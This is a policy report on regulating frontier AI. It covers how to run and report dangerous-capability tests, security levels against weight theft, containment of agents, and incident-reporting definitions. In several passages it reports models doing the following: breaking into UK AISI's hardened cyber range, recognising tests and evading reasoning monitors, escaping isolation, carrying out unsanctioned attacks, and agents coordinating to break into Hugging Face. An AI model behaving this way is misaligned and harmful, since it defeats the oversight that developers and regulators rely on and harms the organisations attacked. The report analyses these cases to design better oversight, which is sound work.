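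A more serious problem is that attackers keep trying until something works, unlike a random sample of users. GPT-6 Astra let through 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of tricks. If each attempt had that chance independently, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may detect and ban the attacker first, but a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of protection against a determined person.

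Regulators should require developers to report the number of distinct trials in each test, how they chose them, the grader's error rate and the resulting range of uncertainty. They shouldn't require every test before release to prove a one-in-a-million failure rate. A model used 10 million times a day reaches 3 million uses in about seven hours, so monitoring after release can find rarer failures, but only if somebody notices them.

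### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

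The institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardened cyber range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate Windows account systems for corporate, management and research work. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically looks for attacks on each machine.

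Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. The institute gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
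| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 78%. For GPT-6 Astra it is 76%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%, so testers should decide in advance how to treat interrupted runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% despite its failures.

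The results also depend heavily on the test budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least six of its 12 successes into failures. A 24-hour limit would have done the same to at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes.

Several conditions made the range easier to attack than a real network. It had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The institute had turned off some Windows protections for stored passwords, which worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A router error also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

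Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. The network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit. The institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

A regulator could reasonably infer that both Astra models can break through strong defences on a small Windows network without human help, for a few hundred dollars. It could also infer that they are a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same range. The router error weakens any claim about breaking in from outside, but it weakens this comparison much less.

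It could not infer that a member of the public can do the same with the released product, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test also does not show whether the models would attack a network unasked or could evade alert human defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, provides some evidence on the last point. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's network attack tasks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The obvious next test would use a range with active defenders.

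Irregular also found that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while UK AISI saw the same model defeat a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because each evaluator used its own targets and conditions. But if the law had required only one outside evaluation, officials could have seen either result without the other.

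The institute said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That seems right under the part of the definition that covers novel attacks carried out from a high-level goal, although the goal in this test was narrow. The range's weaknesses justify some doubt, but not enough to treat the models as incapable.

### Joining results in a safety case

A regulator with test results still needs to know why they show that a model is safe enough to release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

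For cyber risk, the main claim might be that releasing a model will not significantly help criminals break into company networks. One way to support it is an inability argument, which tries to show that the model isn't good enough at hacking to help. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would give this argument some support, though not much on their own. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is close to hopeless, so the developer would have to argue that:

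- the model refuses nearly all harmful requests, even from people who try to trick it;
- monitoring catches persistent attackers before they succeed;
- thieves cannot obtain the weights and remove the safeguards;
- the company will find and fix new ways around the safeguards quickly.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the main claim may fail if any of them is false. If the claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 66%. Readers can easily miss this when a report presents the four results separately.

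Safety cases suit aeroplanes better than AI models. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally design a system to a precise specification, and its parts behave predictably. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and its behaviour can change with a new prompt, tool or update. A safety case for AI should therefore state which changes would invalidate it. Developers may also argue that a new model is no worse than an existing one, but this argument is weak if nobody has shown that the existing one is safe.

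The developer writes its own safety case and can leave out unfavorable evidence. The format can't prevent this, but a critical reader can find gaps more easily in a safety case than in a long list of scores. A law could require each safety case to include a section on the strongest evidence against its main claim.

### What California and the EU ask for

SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose their own assessments. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Kodama and Chen explain that, under section 22757.15, developers can be fined up to $1m per violation for breaking their framework or making certain false or misleading statements. But the law sets no minimum number of trials and no standard for drawing out a model's abilities. A developer that does only five runs after promising 20 has therefore broken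 the law, but it could have complied by promising five.

The EU Code sets demands on the quality of the evaluation itself.

| Matter | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the tests | Whatever the developer's framework describes | Capabilities, tendencies and effects, with some open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) |
| Testers' resources | No set standard | Adequate model access, documentation, time, computing power and staff (Appendix 3.4) |
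| Outside evaluators | The developer must say whether it used them | Required, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" (Appendix 3.5) |
| Unacceptable result | Whatever the developer's framework describes | Measurable risk levels that the developer sets, with safety margins (Measure 4.1) |
| Decision to go ahead | The developer must follow its own framework | Only if the developer finds the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2) |

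Under the Code, "adequate access" may include access to a version of the model with minimal safeguards, the model's written reasoning and some of its internal calculations, where security allows. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy for four business days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. The institute may have had longer for other tests, but four days leaves little time to find and fix a setup error and rerun the test.

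The safety margins are one of the Code's best features. Developers must allow for the chance that their tests didn't bring out a model's full ability, that new abilities will appear later, or that people will get around the safeguards. For example, a company whose limit is a 20% success rate on some task might have to act at 10%. The company still chooses both numbers, so the Code can require a careful process but doesn't guarantee a strict limit.

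The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is a weakness because it relies on the kind of comparison that Lee and colleagues warn about. It makes sense for minor updates, but a developer should have to show similar results on current tests as well as a similar design.

A legislature that wants better tests without the length of the EU Code could take SB 53 and add requirements on access, elicitation and outside evaluators. These would go out of date much more slowly than a list of approved tests. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", but the models solved it the first time the institute tried them.

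### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. A year later, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. These figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend. But OpenAI's system card (its published safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model recognized evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

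OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the tests, it misbehaves in 5% of the rest. If it recognises 90% but doesn't always say so, it misbehaves in 30% of the rest. Testers who count only the tests a model says it recognises could therefore badly underestimate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

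Test recognition is a more serious problem for propensity tests than for other tests. A model that breaks into a hardened network in a test has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less informative, because the model might have held back on purpose. Test recognition largely doesn't affect filters that run outside the model, but it may affect the model's own refusals.

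Developers can make tests more realistic, which Anthropic called an urgent need after the Sonnet 4.5 results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's own use of Codex. Such scenarios should be harder to tell from real work, although a more capable model may still notice small differences. The law should require developers to report how often a model recognised that it was being tested in each test, how they measured this, and whether recognition changed its behaviour. Developers should then compare the test results with what monitoring finds in real use. For now, a good score on a propensity test should be given much less weight than a bad one.

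### Risks without a settled test

Critics can also object that a law should not require tests nobody knows how to do well. Loss of control is on both California's and the EU's lists, but it is hard to test for because a model that would evade its overseers has a reason to behave well while they watch. Testers can at least measure the abilities a model would need to evade them. The GPT-6 Astra card, for instance, covers how well the model evades monitors and controls its own written reasoning. If a model can't do these things when testers help it try, it probably can't do them alone. As models get better at them, this reassurance disappears and developers must depend more on outside controls.

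Self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI development, is even harder to test. Kodama and Chen's summary of the two regimes doesn't list it as a separate risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol fell below the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but only for the lower High level in self-improvement. A test can show that a model is good at research tasks, but whether the model would speed up a company's research beyond the company's ability to oversee it also depends on computing power, staff and how much work the staff hand over to the model.

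These gaps justify changing what the duty requires, but not dropping it. Where no good test exists, the developer should have to say so, give the partial evidence it has, and explain which precautions it takes instead. According to its safety overview, OpenAI already runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model's use inside the company. A law could require such a check while the methods are still immature, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

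### Tests tuned to pass, and tests that do harm

Developers learn what their tests measure and may train their models to do well on them. In OpenAI's test of whether models exceed an authorised target, GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But in the same month UK AISI found that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such results can arise without cheating by the developer, because a model may learn to avoid one familiar kind of misbehaviour without becoming more restrained in general.

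Selective reporting can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose five independent tests would each catch a dangerous model half the time. The chance that at least one test misses it is 97%, so a developer that chooses which result to publish can nearly always find a reassuring one. The law should therefore require developers to list every relevant test they ran, including those they abandoned, and to state whether they trained the model on similar tasks.

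Evaluators can also keep some tests secret. OpenAI built a new private benchmark after concerns that material from older ones had leaked into training data. Outsiders can't examine a secret test, but evaluators could publish it after retiring it.

Some tests are dangerous to run, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The security news site CyberScoop reported that in UK AISI's own incident last summer, agents took unsanctioned actions over the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% (95% range roughly 4% to 15%). At that rate, about 250 of 3,000 such runs would involve unsanctioned actions, so testers can't simply repeat a hazardous test until they have enough data for a precise estimate.

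It is better to run the most dangerous tests only a few times, in strong containment, than to skip them and leave criminals or customers to discover the same abilities with fewer people watching. Where testers need many tests, they should use harmless substitutes. Containment can make a test less realistic, for instance if agents lose internet access that a real attacker would have. This is usually acceptable, but the test report should mention it because it may make a model look weaker than it is.

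A workable clause on testing must state:

- which risks the developer must cover, and that it must write a specific scenario and a claim that a test could disprove for each;
- that the developer must record the number of runs, the stopping rule and the result that would defeat the claim before testing begins;
- the minimum access, time and resources for testers, including a version of the model without refusals;
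- that the developer must test capabilities, tendencies and safeguards separately, and explain in a safety case how the results fit together;
- which conditions, errors and signs of test recognition the report must describe;
- how to calculate and report uncertainty, and that an inconclusive test of a dangerous ability counts against the model;
- what the developer must do when no adequate test exists;
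- when a test is too hazardous to run without special containment.

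## Specifying security that can be verified

Test results describe a model that its developer controls. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer tested, and won't report incidents or answer to a regulator. Poor security also undermines evidence, because an inspector can't rely on a company's logs to establish what happened if an intruder, an employee or an AI agent can alter them.

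A security law needs to protect more than the model weights. Someone who breaks into a company's other systems can read its plans, change its code or falsify its records without touching a model. And when a developer tests an agent's hacking ability, the agent could attack other people's computers from the test environment, even if the weights are perfectly secure.

### Starting from a named attacker

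Nobody can check whether a company has met a duty to be "secure", because no system withstands every attacker. A duty to keep out a particular kind of attacker is easier to check. RAND (2024) set out five security levels on this principle in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They built the levels in four steps:

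1. They described five attackers by their staff, time, money and existing access.
2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery, planted devices and military takeover.
3. They estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each attacker against an average technology company with only ordinary protections.
4. They generally assigned each protection to the lowest level at which the attacker had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks.

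| Level | Attacker the company should be able to stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1m, or existing access to the company |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10m |
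| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1bn |

Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the first three attackers but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company that aims for level 3 can reasonably leave those eight for later, but it can't ignore any category of attack, because strong passwords, for example, don't stop a bribed engineer. A $180 USB cable, one of the cheaper tools on the market, gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

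The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Each score applies to a single operation. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. RAND adds that most state operations go undiscovered for years, so a list based on known attacks probably understates the threat.

Later work has extended the levels without replacing them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same method to know-how, such as a better way to train a model. It identifies 44 methods of attack and proposes a separate set of five levels. Another group has drafted the first version of a standard for the original level 5. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare, so that developers could still reach that level in 2028 or 2029.

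*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. This is an outsider's estimate, and a law requiring companies to prove their security level would give officials better evidence.

AI is also changing what each attacker can do with a given budget. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network at a median cost of $168 a run, so the level 2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for about 59 runs. The institute ran the model without its cyber safeguards, so a criminal can't simply buy the same result. But a standard that measures attackers only by human staff and money will become weaker each year as AI improves. The standard should assume that each attacker has the best AI tools they could plausibly obtain.

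### What existing rules demand

The EU Code of Practice follows the named-attacker approach. Under Measure 6.1, each company that signs must set a "security goal" that specifies whom its protections should stop. As Kodama and Chen explain, the goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also take into account the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

This minimum looks close to RAND's level 3. The Code adds "other expected threat actors", which should include foreign intelligence agencies if a developer expects them to target it, as any leading developer should. But the developer decides which actors to expect, so a drafter who wants protection against states should name them explicitly.

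The Code also lists protections. Those against insider threats include background checks on people who could access the weights, training in recognising such threats, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. A company may substitute another protection if it achieves the same objective. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the protections must last until the developer releases the model publicly or retires it.

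California's SB 53 does not specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. It requires a large developer to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", and to follow that description. A company can therefore comply by promising to stop only amateurs and doing so, while a company that promises to stop a state agency and falls short risks a fine. Outsiders can at least compare the descriptions across companies.

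The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is broader but much less strict. It is voluntary, and the government wrote it as the basis for an international standard, EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems in general, including a bank's customised chatbot. Developers "shall" keep an audit trail of their models, datasets and prompts, separate their development environments from other systems, and assess outside suppliers, but they only "should" use independent security testers. Where weights could be confidential, developers must give them "proportionate protections", a requirement too vague for an inspector to test.

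The code is therefore a sensible baseline for a developer's ordinary systems but a poor standard for protecting frontier weights. A legislature could apply EN 304 223 to the ordinary systems and write a separate requirement for the weights, defined by the kinds of attacker the developer must be able to keep out. Certification against the baseline alone should not count as evidence that a company can keep out an intelligence agency.

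### Containment as a security duty

Most security rules assume that the threat comes from a person. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary advice for companies whose own agents may be the threat. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. Among its measures are:

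- giving an agent access only to the systems and information its task requires;
- using infrastructure once and then discarding it, and blocking unintended communication between agents;
- restricting network access to an approved list of addresses, through a gateway that the company monitors;
- watching for any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved;
- building a quick way to stop agents, and attacking the controls in a trial before relying on them.

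These measures fairly closely match the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in. Disposable infrastructure would have removed the shared package store through which OpenAI's agents coordinated, and a strict list of permitted addresses should have kept them away from Hugging Face. Such controls can still fail, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI now wants governments to require developers and the companies that host or deploy models to secure the systems they control.

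Containment duties must also cover contractors. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes how a configuration error let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service while Irregular, a security firm, was testing it. If only the developer has a duty to contain the model, it may in practice avoid that duty by sending the model elsewhere for testing. The law should require the developer to verify the contractor's environment before sending the model, and make the contractor responsible for running that environment safely.

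Containment should start well before release, ideally when an agent first gets access to tools or a network. The UK AI Security Institute's October advice on the most urgently needed practices supports this by stressing the risks that now emerge during development.

After its own incident, the AI Security Institute strengthened its containment with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre before it resumed testing. A law could likewise require developers to show that repaired containment works before they restart the activity that failed.

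### What counts as proof

A regulator can ask for five main kinds of proof, and a company can do well on one while failing another.

| Proof | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Who is responsible and which protections the company has chosen | Whether staff use the protections |
| Certification | That an assessor found the company met a standard at a certain time | Whether the standard would stop the named attacker |
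| Penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in | That a method of attack works, or that a team with a given budget failed | That a stronger or luckier team would fail |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether protections keep working between visits | Anything the monitors do not cover |
| Inspection | Whether records, equipment and staff accounts agree | What happened out of sight, unless reliable records exist |

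Reviewing documents is the cheapest check and should come first, because other assessors can use the documents to decide what to examine. Under a law that requires only documents, as SB 53 largely does, regulators can verify little more than that a plan exists. Certification adds an outside opinion, but its value depends on which systems the assessor examined. For example, a certificate for a company's office network is no evidence that the machines storing its model weights are secure.

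Penetration test results need the same context as model evaluation results. If three experts spend two weeks trying to reach the weights and fail, that is useful evidence about a level 2 attacker but almost none about 100 people with a year and state resources. Even if five equally capable teams all fail, the true success rate for such teams could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The test report should therefore include the testers' budget, time, AI tools, starting access and forbidden methods, since a test that ruled out bribery or entering the building did not cover those risks.

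Testers can save time by starting from a simulated breach. The company gives them an ordinary employee's or supplier's account, and they try to reach the weights from there. This also helps answer the more important question of how much damage an intruder could do after one mistake.

Inspectors can measure some protections directly. RAND points out that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to detect or block. Transferring a 2-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.4 hours. If the company limits total outgoing traffic from the machines that store the model to ten megabits per second, the transfer takes about 18.5 days, or more than four days if a thief compresses the file to a quarter of its size. An inspector can measure the limit and check that no other connection bypasses it.

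An inspector can also test the company's monitors by secretly starting transfers of harmless files that resemble model weights. If the monitors catch all of 60 such transfers, they probably miss fewer than 5% of similar ones, by the same calculation as for a model's safeguards. The result covers only the kinds of transfer that the inspector tried, so the inspector should vary them.

Logs need protection from the people and agents whose actions they record. One method is to add to each entry a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every hash, so the company should send the latest one to an independent body at regular intervals. The company can then prove that nobody has rewritten the log since, without revealing its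 contents. This method can't show that the system recorded an event, so the inspector's surprise transfers are still useful.

Inspectors can consider these kinds of evidence together. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI developers, modeled on bank and nuclear supervision. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories. An examiner on site can ask why a log has a gap or why an engineer has an unusual permission, which no certificate will show. But each examiner is another person with sensitive access, and must pass the same background checks and follow the same restrictions as employees.

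Most of the detail has to stay confidential, including network plans, unrepaired weaknesses, exact alarm settings and information about individual employees. The public could still learn which attacker the company claims to stop, who tested the claim and when, how many serious weaknesses they found, and how long the company took to fix them. A company can reasonably delay publication until it has repaired a weakness, but without a time limit it could hide the weakness from the public by never repairing it.

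### Two breaches that did not reach the weights

On 9 October 2026 an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The technology site TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

SB 53's security provision would probably not have applied, because it concerns weights. The EU Code's background checks and insider training come closer, but they are meant to protect models, and a person can pass a background check and later betray an employer. RAND's list of ways to obtain weights includes eavesdropping and planted devices, since an attacker can use what executives say to prepare the next step. RAND's later work fits the case better, because it covers the loss of valuable know-how through a brief conversation or a glimpse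 of a screen.

A suitable requirement would be to control entry to sensitive rooms and search them regularly for recording devices. If a device was found, the evidence would include the device, door records and the dates of searches. If the company had searched the room every 30 days, and its searches were reliable, investigators would know that the device had been there for no more than 30 days. Without an earlier search, they might have no good way to estimate what it had recorded.

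A legislature should still hesitate before ordering companies to protect every executive conversation. Most trade secrets are the company's own concern, and close surveillance of staff can discourage whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects when they take serious concerns to the attorney general. A narrower duty would cover rooms where people discuss security arrangements or especially dangerous capabilities. It would also bar the company from using insider monitoring to identify people who make protected reports.

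In the other case, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, tested Anthropic's security uninvited. They said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The security news site eSecurity Planet reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

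A duty to protect only weights might not have applied here either. The UK government's code would have been more useful, because it requires developers to keep an inventory of their systems and the connections between them, and to assess the security of outside components and providers. The records for the software that Cathedral's agents used should show what it could access, who approved that access and when someone last reviewed it.

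Access logs with outside fingerprints could have helped settle how far the agents got. A penetration test that started from the same supplier's software could have shown whether an intruder could get from the salary records to the weights, which matters more for public safety. Anthropic's statement that the agents did not reach the weights is reassuring about this intrusion, but it doesn't show that a more patient attacker would have failed.

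*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. Using a model is different from possessing its weights, since Anthropic could presumably cut off the group's access. A law should treat the two separately but cover both, because even temporary use of a strong hacking model can do harm.

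The law should also settle the dispute over Cathedral's methods. The EU Code forbids retaliation against people who test models in good faith, under certain conditions, but it does not clearly protect those who enter a company's payroll system. Developers should have to publish which systems outsiders may test, what they must not touch and whom they should tell. Researchers would have guaranteed legal protection only if they kept to those terms.

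### Ageing controls, slower research and state help

A law that requires a certain password length or brand of alarm will soon be out of date, and may keep companies paying for protections that no longer help. This is a good reason for the statute to specify the type of attacker developers must defend against and the result required, and to leave specific controls to a standard that officials can revise each year. But approved lists of network addresses, limits on who can copy weights, and logs that agents can't edit have long been sound practice, and should be mandatory unless a developer gives a written justification for omitting them.

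Strict security also slows research, because engineers will run fewer experiments if they must request approval for each one. RAND suggests that protecting weights need not slow research very much, since most people who use a model do not need to read or copy the whole weight file. They can use an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations need more access, and the law should let them have it on closely guarded machines.

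The EU Code gives outside testers deep access to a model only as far as security allows. That is fair, but a reluctant developer could use it as an excuse to keep testers out. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should have to tell the regulator why and offer an alternative, such as letting the testers work on its premises. Tighter containment can also delay tests, as it did at the AI Security Institute, where the riskiest evaluations stopped for weeks. Such delays seem acceptable now that agents have acted against real people.

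The objection that companies need state help is the hardest to answer, because it is largely correct. No company can be expected to resist an armed break-in or a military takeover, both on RAND's list, or to know as much about secret attack methods as an intelligence agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* finds that current best practice falls short of level 5. It says developers will probably not reach that level before AI can automate much of AI research, unless industry and governments coordinate far more closely. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

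If a law demanded level 5 next year, every developer would fail to comply, and regulators would end up ignoring the requirement or exempting everyone. A better law would require proof of level 3 now and set a date for level 4, at least for models whose theft would be most dangerous. It would also require developers to prepare early for level 5, for example by choosing suitable sites and hardware. Meanwhile, the government would decide what help to provide, which might include intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and skilled teams to test defences.

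A state that helps a company protect its model weights could also take them. RAND mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign, but it notes that security is much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of attacking domestic targets. A law that gives officials access to a company to strengthen its security should state what they may examine and forbid them to copy the weights without separate legal authority.

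A workable clause on security must state:

- which attackers the developer must be able to stop, including the AI tools they are likely to have, and by what date;
- which protections apply to weights, which to the company's other systems and which to agents in training or testing;
- the minimum containment for an agent, and what the developer must verify before restarting after a failure;
- how the duties extend to suppliers, contractors and outside testers;
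- which tests and inspections must support the company's documents, and what resources the testers must have;
- which logs the developer must keep, for how long, and how it must protect them from alteration;
- what the developer must publish, what only the regulator may see, and how long publication can wait for a repair;
- who updates the list of controls, and what help the state must provide before the highest levels become binding.

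## Specifying what must be reported, when and to whom

Good logs help a developer reconstruct an incident, but the law must still specify which incidents to report. In 2026 developers mostly decided that for themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices. It reviews nine American industries that already have such systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table compares the paper's options with California's choices in SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

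| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly keeping the state informed |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, staff, users, victims, governments | Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Mostly harm |
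| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, encouraged for others |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Exempt from public records requests |
| What follows a report | Sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Official review and an anonymised annual summary |

The first choice, whether reporting is meant to serve learning, accountability or both, affects most of the others. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both goals, because they often call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer its mistakes to the agency that would impose it. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

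For frontier AI, a regulator could run a compulsory reporting channel for serious incidents, and a body that can't punish anyone could run a protected channel for lesser ones. CAISI or UK AISI would suit running the protected channel, since they test models but do not enforce laws.

### Who reports, and to whom

Developers know most about what their agents did, but the organisation that an agent attacks may notice first, as Hugging Face probably did. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

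Nobody can give a figure like that 91% for AI incidents, but a regulator with two separate reporting channels could estimate one. Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year, victims report 40, and 20 appear in both sets. Developers reported half of the incidents that victims reported, so if the two groups report independently, developers probably reported about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 120. The regulator knows of 80, so about 40 went unreported. In practice, the number of unreported incidents would probably be higher, because both groups are more likely to notice the most conspicuous incidents.

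SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but it only requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers. It also doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation its model has attacked. Both seem to be mistakes. A victim that has been warned can change its passwords and fix the vulnerability while an attack is still going on, which a state office can't do for it.

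### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim describe four stages in how an incident develops. A hazard is a weakness in a system, such as a shared software store through which supposedly isolated agents can communicate. It becomes a situation when the system meets an outside environment, for instance when those agents find a route to the internet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that did. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents.

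Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

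A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

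The first three parts of the definition all require harm. If someone stole the weights of a highly dangerous model, the developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft until someone was harmed.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

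The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Legal test | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53: interference with weights that causes injury | No. Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but the known damage was far below the threshold |
| SB 53: loss of control that causes injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but there was no known injury |
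| SB 53: deception of the developer | Arguable |
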